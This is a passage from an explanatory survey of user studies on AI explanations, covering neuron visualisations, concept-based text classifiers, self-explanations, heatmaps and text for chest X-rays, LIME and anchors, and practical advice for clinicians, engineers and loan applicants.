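The experiment can't show whether the synthetic pictures lack the necessary information or whether people fail to extract it. The results for the blurred photographs suggest that people's failure to extract information is at least part of the problem. Those photographs pointed directly to the most important patch, which should have been a strong hint, yet people who saw them did no better than the others.

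### Larger networks are no easier to read

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, so these results might not apply to newer networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) therefore repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with nine image networks. The smallest, InceptionV1, has 6.8 million weights and the largest has 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 30 different people judged each unit.

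With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network, although there was reason to expect higher scores for larger ones. If polysemantic neurons exist because a network has too few neurons for the things it represents, a network with more neurons should need to mix fewer things in each neuron. People scored slightly lower on the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on InceptionV1. The networks' own accuracy at classifying photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people scored no higher on the more accurate ones.

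Photographs also helped people more than synthetic pictures did for every network on which the researchers tested both. They did not test synthetic pictures for vision transformers because there is no generally accepted way to make them for these models. Training ResNet-50 to resist deliberate, barely visible changes to its inputs made its synthetic pictures easier to understand, but photographs were still far more helpful.

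The 80% accuracy overstates how easy the units are to understand, because it was measured on photographs with extreme activations. Zimmermann and colleagues report that accuracy fell sharply when they made the task harder. Similarly, labels for neurons tend to describe a neuron's strongest activations better than its moderate ones.

A similar test could check Cammarata's claim that nearly all the last-layer neurons in his retrained InceptionV1 are easy to interpret. If he is right, strangers who see example photographs should predict those neurons' activations, including moderate ones, much better than they could for the original network. The test by Zimmermann and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it compared existing networks, none of which had been designed to have clear neurons. We also can't draw conclusions from it about language models, most of which are far larger and work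 on text.

### Rating features instead of predicting them

*FaCT*, by Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), tests sparse autoencoder features, rather than single feature maps, on people. The researchers built the autoencoder into an image network, so the network has to use the features to reach its output. The network is also designed so that the features' contributions add up exactly to the class score, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to each feature's activation. A heatmap of a feature therefore divides its activation exactly among the pixels.

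Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable each set of ten images was on a scale from 1 to 5. The images in a set all strongly activated the same unit, which was either one of 200 autoencoder features or one of 60 ordinary feature maps. Each feature appeared in two versions, with and without heatmaps, and no volunteer saw both.

People rated the autoencoder features much higher than the feature maps. This is some evidence that features can be clearer than neurons, at least in this kind of image network. Heatmaps raised the ratings further, by about half a point for features in early layers. The largest increases were for simple patterns, such as a plain background or an upward curve, that are hard to notice in a set of otherwise unrelated photographs.

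Some of the half-point difference may come from how the researchers chose the features for this comparison. They show results only for features that had an average rating of 2.5 or less without heatmaps. They divided the 38 volunteers into ten groups, so only about four people rated each version. With so few ratings, some features will get a low average by chance, and a new group would tend to rate them higher even if nothing had changed. Comparing all 200 features, or having a separate group choose the low-rated ones, would avoid this.

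The study also didn't ask anyone to predict an activation. People may rate a feature as interpretable because the ten images obviously share something, and then wrongly predict which new images will activate it. Borowski and colleagues collected people's impressions of synthetic pictures as well as their predictions, and found that the impressions varied greatly between people.

### Explaining text in named concepts

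Some of the largest reported gains for verbal explanations come from a text classifier called ECO-Concept. Sun, Wang and colleagues designed it to use concepts that people can understand (*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, 2025). It learns 20 concepts for each task, scores how strongly each word in a text belongs to each concept, and adds up the scores for each concept. A weighted sum of these 20 totals decides the output, so the concepts are part of the calculation rather than a description added afterward.

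GPT-4o reads the ten texts in which a concept is strongest and describes the concept in words. GPT-4o-mini then receives the description and marks the words that fit it in other texts. Training penalises disagreement between these marks and the classifier's own word scores:

penalty for a concept = importance × average over texts of Σ (a − s)²

Here a is the classifier's score for a word, s is GPT-4o-mini's mark, and the sum covers all the words in a text. The penalty pushes the classifier towards concepts that a short description can capture, especially when those concepts strongly influence the output.

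To test whether this helps people, the researchers asked participants to predict the classifier's output on beer reviews and news articles, the two tasks on which people did worst without explanations. Participants also rated their confidence. The table includes three other methods that explain texts through concepts.

| Explanation | Beer: accuracy | Beer: confidence | News: accuracy | News: confidence |
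|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

Every method improved people's predictions, and ECO-Concept improved them most. But people saw an explanation of the same text whose output they had to predict, which may have revealed the answer. For example, if an explanation marks some words in a review as "praise for the taste", the reader can predict the output while knowing little else about the classifier.

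Sun and colleagues say their explanations increase people's trust in the predictions. Confidence rose slightly for news articles, but for beer reviews it was lower with every kind of explanation than with none, although accuracy was higher. The beer-review result is the reverse of Hong and Roth's, in which confidence rose much more than accuracy.

People also took an "intruder" test, in which they saw four cases and picked the one that didn't belong to the same concept as the others. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People scored between 70% and 90% for ECO-Concept on seven tasks, and between 35% and 75% for ProtoTEx. This shows that people see the examples of a concept as belonging together, but not that they know how the concept affects the output.

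ECO-Concept is built on RoBERTa, a small model by current standards. The researchers list larger language models as future work, so it isn't yet clear whether 20 describable concepts would be enough for a model that does more than classify texts.

### Predicting a model from its self-explanations

People learned much less from self-explanations in Hong and Roth's experiment, where their accuracy rose by only two points. The task was harder than the one for ECO-Concept because people had to predict the model's answer to an altered question. The explanation of the original answer couldn't give away the new one, so people had to work out how it applied to the altered question.

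One reason may be that self-explanations often justify a single answer without saying which changes to the question would alter it.

Another possibility is that people miss information in the explanations. Mayne and colleagues measured gains as a share of the possible improvement. By that measure, the people in Hong and Roth's experiment gained (63.4 − 61.4)/(100 − 61.4), or about 5%. The language models that made the predictions in Mayne and colleagues' study gained at least 11%, but the two studies used different models and questions, so the difference is only suggestive.

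### Reading long rules

The results for ECO-Concept and self-explanations don't show how well people can use rules, which is a different task. Someone with the flu model's rule in front of them can work out the output without having learned anything about the model beforehand. But they have to check every condition correctly, and this gets harder as the rule gets longer.

Small mistakes add up quickly as rules get longer. If a reader judges each condition correctly 98% of the time and has to check all of them, they will make no mistakes on a three-condition rule about 94% of the time, but on a ten-condition rule only about 82% of the time. MUSE's rules for predicting depression have ten conditions on average. A study of rules should therefore record people's mistakes and the time they take, separately from the fidelity of the rules. It should also state whether people could see the rules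 while they answered, because answering from memory tests recall as well.

### How much accuracy improved

The table puts results on a common scale where they include a comparison without explanations. The last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain.

| Explanation | People | What they predicted | Without it | With it | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
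| Photographs that activate a feature map | 10 in a laboratory | Which new photograph activates it more | About 50% | 92% | 84% |
| Synthetic pictures of what activates a feature map | The same 10 | Which new photograph activates it more | About 50% | 82% | 64% |
| Synthetic pictures of what activates a feature map | Groups of 50 online | Which partly covered photograph activates it more | 60% | 67% | 18% |
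| ECO-Concept, for beer reviews | Survey participants | The classifier's output for the explained text | 80.8% | 98.3% | 91% |
| ECO-Concept, for news articles | Survey participants | The classifier's output for the explained text | 70.8% | 86.7% | 54% |
| Self-explanations | 28 people | A language model's answer to an altered question | 61.4% | 63.4% | 5% |

In the 2017 and 2020 experiments, saliency maps helped people predict the model's output only slightly or not at all. People shown neuron signals became much better at predicting strong activations and slightly better at finding the part of an image that caused them. People could often tell a classifier's output for a text from a verbal explanation of that text, but they improved by only two points when applying a self-explanation to a new question.

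Most of these gains were measured in people without special training. Knowledge of neural networks made no difference in the one experiment on neuron signals that compared experts with other people. The radiologists gave their opinions of saliency maps but were not tested on prediction or diagnosis, so their study does not show how the maps would affect clinicians' predictions or diagnoses.

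## Comparing the three kinds and choosing between them

In a fair comparison of the three kinds of explanation, people see the same cases and the same advice, and only the explanation varies. A few researchers have compared heatmaps with text, or importance scores with rules, in this way. No controlled trial seems to have compared neuron signals with both of the other kinds.

### Heatmaps and text on chest X-rays

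*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays. The trial was not aimed at specialist radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI model suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the person said whether it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion was right for 70% of the X-rays.

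Each person saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a short text and 20 with both, in random order. The same image classifier made every suggestion, so its accuracy couldn't explain any difference between the conditions, but participants believed they were working with four different AI models. Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. A language component trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the texts, using the classifier's suggestion and image features.

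Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much clinically correct information it contained. Kayser and colleagues treated ratings in the upper half as good and the rest as poor. An explanation matches the advice if it is a good explanation of right advice or a poor explanation of wrong advice. The latter is useful because it can reveal the mistake.

| Cases | Comparison | Difference in people's accuracy |
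|---|---|---|
| All | Any two conditions | None significant |
| Wrong advice | Text against heatmap | −6.2 points |
| Wrong advice | Text against both together | −7.3 points |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Text against heatmap | +6.6 points |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Text against both together | +5.7 points |
| Explanation matches advice | Both together against none | +6.3 points |
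| Explanation matches advice | Both together against text | +7.1 points |
| Explanation matches advice | Both together against heatmap | +4.5 points |
| Explanation doesn't match | Heatmap against none | −4.9 points |

People accepted the advice more often with text alone (67.3% of the time) than in the other conditions (63.8% on average). This helped when the advice was right but did harm when it was wrong, especially if the text was good. People were 10.1 points more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a good text than when it came with no explanation. In one example, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the radiologists still rated its explanations highly.

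With heatmaps, people's accuracy depended more on the quality of the explanation. A poor heatmap helped them notice wrong advice, but it also made them less likely to follow right advice. They were most accurate when they had both a heatmap and text and the explanation matched the advice. For cases where the explanation matched, the researchers' statistical model predicts 76.5% accuracy with text alone, which implies about 77% with no explanation, 79% with a heatmap and 84% with both.

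A hospital could not get the 6.3-point gain by showing explanations only when they match the advice, because knowing that they match requires knowing whether the advice is right. It would get both matching and mismatching cases, and the trial found no significant benefit across all cases. The mix in a hospital would also differ from the trial's, because the researchers chose X-rays whose explanations were spread as evenly as possible over the rating scale. The main results involve many comparisons and were not adjusted for their number, so any single difference of 5 or 6 points is tentative.

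People's preferences poorly predicted which explanations helped them. Text had the best average rank (1.85 out of 4), followed by text with a heatmap (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and a heatmap alone (3.11). On average, participants thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. People also took longer when they had explanations, spending 36.0 seconds on an X-ray with none, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

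### Clinical correctness and faithfulness

The radiologists' ratings measured whether an explanation was true of the patient, not of the model. If the classifier relied on a hospital's watermark, a text could describe the lungs correctly and still be unfaithful to the model, while a heatmap that faithfully highlighted the watermark would get a low rating.

More faithful explanations would therefore not always improve decisions. A faithful heatmap shows the doctor that the classifier relied on the watermark, which helps when the classifier is wrong. But if the classifier happens to be right, the doctor may reject a correct finding because of the heatmap, even though the doctor now understands the model better.

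The trial can't show whether either kind of explanation taught people how the model works, because nobody had to predict its output. Baer and colleagues raise this objection to several studies of wrong explanations. People who decide less accurately may have misunderstood the model, or may just have trusted it more or less than before.

### Overreliance in other trials

To measure overreliance, a researcher can ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. The researcher then measures how often people switch when they were wrong and the advice is right, and how often they switch when they were right and the advice is wrong. A useful explanation raises the first rate without raising the second.

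*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at trials in which the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. Text was the most convincing kind of explanation for people with no experience of AI. With text, they switched to right suggestions 76.7% of the time and to wrong ones 73.3% of the time, so it hardly helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable main result, that adding text raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance. Explanations did not have a detectably different effect on how often people followed right advice than on how often they followed wrong advice, so people may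 have agreed a little more often whether the advice was right or wrong.

Some evidence, however, suggests that visual explanations can mislead people more than text does. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, cites earlier work in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text, and wrong explanations of both kinds together could doubly mislead people. This could be consistent with the X-ray trial, where mismatched heatmaps also lowered accuracy. A vivid but wrong mark on an image may mislead people more than a blurred heatmap does.

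Wrong explanations can accompany right advice too. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) had 136 people identify birds, first alone and then with advice and an explanation, which was either text or pictures of similar birds. The researchers varied the correctness of the advice and the explanation independently. *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by the same team, gives two examples. A correct suggestion of a cerulean warbler came with a wrong description, "a white belly and a grey head", while a wrong suggestion of an American goldfinch came with a good description of a goldfinch.

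Both the correctness of explanations and people's knowledge of birds affected how they relied on the AI and how well they did with it. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), which also reports a study of 136 people, found that the effect of text and pictures depended on people's cognitive style, such as whether they take in information better from words or from images. The best kind of explanation may differ between two people with the same job. *Visual, textual or hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) examines how expertise changes the effect of visual, textual and combined explanations.

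A wrong explanation can also do harm after people stop using the AI. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect written explanations made people worse at the task, even when they later did it on their own.

### Importance scores against rules

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, directly tested how well people understood the model. They compared four kinds of explanation: LIME's importance scores; anchors, the one-way rules that almost guarantee an output; prototypes, which show a similar case from the training data; and decision boundaries, which show a small set of edits that reverses the output. A fifth group saw all four together.

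The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network labelled movie reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for new cases, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and predicted the new cases again. The model was wrong on half the cases in this test, so knowing the right answers did not help students predict its outputs. In the other test, they saw a case and its output and predicted the output after a change to the input, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one.

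The table shows the change in accuracy after students saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

| Explanation | Movie reviews | Income | Forward test | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) | +5.7 (±9.1) | +5.3 (±10.6) |
| Anchors | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) | +0.9 (±10.5) | +5.7 (±7.9) |
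| Prototypes | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) | −2.6 (±9.6) | +9.5 (±8.6) |
| Decision boundaries | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) | −0.9 (±11.9) | +2.5 (±11.6) |
| All four together | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) | −2.1 (±8.5) | +7.4 (±9.4) |

Only two of the 20 results are statistically significant (LIME on income and prototypes on changed inputs), and chance alone would produce about one. The experiment also doesn't show that LIME is better than anchors. LIME's advantage on income is about 6 points, but combining the two intervals gives a margin of error of roughly 12 points in either direction. Hase and Bansal advise caution because the intervals are wide.

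An anchor doesn't help people predict the output for a text that lacks the anchor words. In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the output for a version with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other words changed. The anchor didn't apply to this version, and LIME didn't help either, because it gave every word a very small score. Only 7 of 13 answers were right.

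As in the X-ray trial, ratings did not show which explanations helped. Students gave the highest ratings to LIME and the combination of all four, but they were not detectably more likely to predict correctly when they rated an explanation higher.

### Combining the kinds

People often ask for combined explanations. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds, complained that heatmaps showed what the AI was using but not why, and many suggested combining two or more kinds of explanation. Morrison and colleagues cite a study by Robbemond and colleagues in which combinations of text, audio and graphics led to better performance than single kinds. But Hase and Bansal's combination produced no clear gain, and the combination in the X-ray trial helped only when the explanation matched the advice. Several explanations also give readers more to remember, and the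 extra ones may be wrong.

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) combines all three kinds. For one photograph, it finds the five feature maps that contributed most to the output and shows where each was active in the photograph. It also shows six other images that strongly activate each map. GPT-4o then names the pattern these images share, explains how it relates to the output, and writes a summary.

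For a photograph of a lizard, the summary gives "lizards" a weight of 40.62% and splits the rest among four other concepts. The five weights add up to exactly 100%, so they seem to be shares of the top five's total, which leaves out every other feature map. A reader could easily mistake 40.62% for a share of the whole prediction.

Another example shows how readily a language model can explain an odd result. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, one of the top feature maps was active on the French fries. The images that activated it most showed sticks and matches. GPT-4o's explanation was that fries look like parallel sticks and often come with cheeseburgers. This may be right, but the feature map could also respond to any parallel lines. Covering the fries and running the network again would show whether they affected the output.

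Twenty-one volunteers rated explanations of eight photographs and found 65% of the concept explanations useful for understanding the prediction. The figure was 92% for the most important concept in each photograph and between 56% and 58% for the other four, so showing fewer concepts might work better. Only 33% of answers rated the summary more helpful than the separate descriptions. The study had no comparison group and the volunteers made no predictions, so it can't show whether adding neuron signals helps.

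Sun combines highlights and text differently, using the highlights to guide the writing of the text instead of placing the two side by side. This is meant to keep the text close to what the model relied on. The same thesis includes a study of how evidence and explanations help people check a model's verdicts on factual claims. Evidence is useful there because it lets people judge the claim for themselves, even if the explanation is unfaithful.

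### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the question in the words of the person who will ask it.
2. If the question is "what would happen if this were different?", change the input, run the model again and show the result. This is more reliable than inferring the answer from an explanation.
3. Otherwise, find out what access you have and use the table below to choose a kind that can answer the question.
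4. Check whether the explanation is faithful. Don't show one that fails, and tell readers if nobody could check it.
5. Decide how people are most likely to misread the explanation, and add a sentence that corrects this.
6. Test the explanation against no explanation, and report the results separately for right and wrong outputs.

| Kind | Question it can answer | Suitable audience | Access needed | Check | Typical misreading | Evidence that people benefit |
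|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which parts of this input mattered? | People who can judge those parts | Gradients, or only outputs for some methods | Randomize the weights; hide the marked parts | "It marks the right place, so the reason is right" | Little for images; one clear gain on income records |
| Neuron signals | What does this part of the network respond to? | Engineers and researchers | Activations | Test the label on new inputs; change the activation | "It responds to flu, so it raises the flu score" | Large gains in predicting strong activations; outputs untested |
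| Rule or anchor | When does the model give this output? | Anyone, if the rule is short | Outputs | Measure fidelity or precision on new cases | "Without this condition, the output would change" | No clear gain for anchors |
| Self-explanation | What reasons does the model offer? | Anyone, with a warning | The model's text | Add a cue; change a factor that the text cites | "These reasons produced the answer" | Two points in predicting answers to altered questions |
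| Heatmap with text | Where is the evidence, and what might it mean? | Professionals checking one case | As for each part | Check each part separately | "They agree, so both are right" | A gain when the explanation matched the advice; none overall |

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that saliency maps taught people about some features the network was sensitive to, but gave them little help in predicting its output. A map may therefore still be worthwhile for someone who wants people to notice a particular feature.

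### A clinician checking one scan

A doctor sees the suggestion "pneumonia" and wants to know whether to accept it. The doctor can judge an area of the scan but not a feature map, and usually has no access to the network. The software's supplier has that access and should run the faithfulness checks.

Based on the X-ray trial, the supplier should not offer text alone. A heatmap with text is a reasonable choice, particularly if the text names a location the doctor can compare with the heatmap. Offering no explanation is also reasonable, since doctors did about as well without one over all cases and saved about seven seconds per scan.

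The supplier can test this kind of explanation by giving the language component a different finding for the same scan. If its explanations for pneumonia and heart failure are equally convincing, they are little evidence for either. The supplier could also add an on-screen warning that an accurate description of the scan doesn't make the suggested finding correct.

Doctors should record a first opinion before seeing the AI's advice, so that the hospital can count how often they switch to right suggestions and to wrong ones, with and without explanations. Specialists may need something else, since the results come mainly from people with less training.

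### An engineer looking for a spurious cue

An engineer suspects that a network detects pneumonia partly from a hospital's watermark. Because the engineer has full access, all three kinds of explanation can be used to look for possible cues. Heatmaps over many scans may show a bright corner. The images that most activate an important feature map may all come from one hospital. A rule fitted to the outputs may include the hospital's name, if the data record it.

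*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested two saliency methods on networks trained with captioned pictures, where the researchers knew whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network's output. Fifty people looked at the maps and identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They reported high confidence in wrong answers about as often as in right ones. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

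The engineer therefore needs to change the cue and measure the output. Suppose the network labels 120 of 200 watermarked scans as pneumonia. That number falls to 70 when the watermark is covered, and to 115 when a patch of the same size covers another corner instead. Covering a corner accounts for a drop of about 5, so the watermark accounts for about 45 of the drop of 50. The engineer could also test the effect in the opposite direction by pasting the watermark onto scans from other hospitals.

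A cue with no fixed place, such as a texture, is harder to cover. The engineer can look for a neuron or feature that responds to the cue, check its label on new scans, and ablate the neuron or feature to see whether the output changes. As with any ablation, a small change wouldn't show that the network doesn't use the cue.

### A person contesting a decision

When a lender's model rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know whether the rejection was a mistake and what would reverse it. The applicant can't run the model, so the lender has to provide the answers.

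The lender should start by showing the applicant the inputs, because the applicant can recognise a wrong income or someone else's debt without understanding the model. It should then change the inputs and run the model again. It might find that an income of $35,000 instead of $30,000 would still have led to refusal, but a debt of $6,000 instead of $12,000 would have led to approval. The first result is also useful, because it saves the applicant from relying on a change that wouldn't work.

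An anchor such as "debt above $10,000 means refusal" can show that the model treats similar applicants the same way, but it doesn't mean that an applicant who pays off the debt will be approved. The income score in a SHAP chart doesn't reliably show how a higher income would affect the decision either. If a language model writes the refusal letter, the lender should run the decision model to check every change the letter recommends.

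One verified change may not teach the applicant how the model treats other changes. Hase and Bansal used decision boundaries to show students edits that reversed an output, but the students became only 2.5 points (±11.6) better at predicting the effect of other changes. Giving applicants several alternatives or letting them try changes themselves would be better.

If the applicant suspects discrimination, changing only the recorded race or sex is too weak a test, because the model may respond to a postcode or job closely related to race or sex. An independent examiner would need to run the model on many applicants and compare the outcomes between groups, since a heatmap or written reason for one refusal can't replace that comparison.
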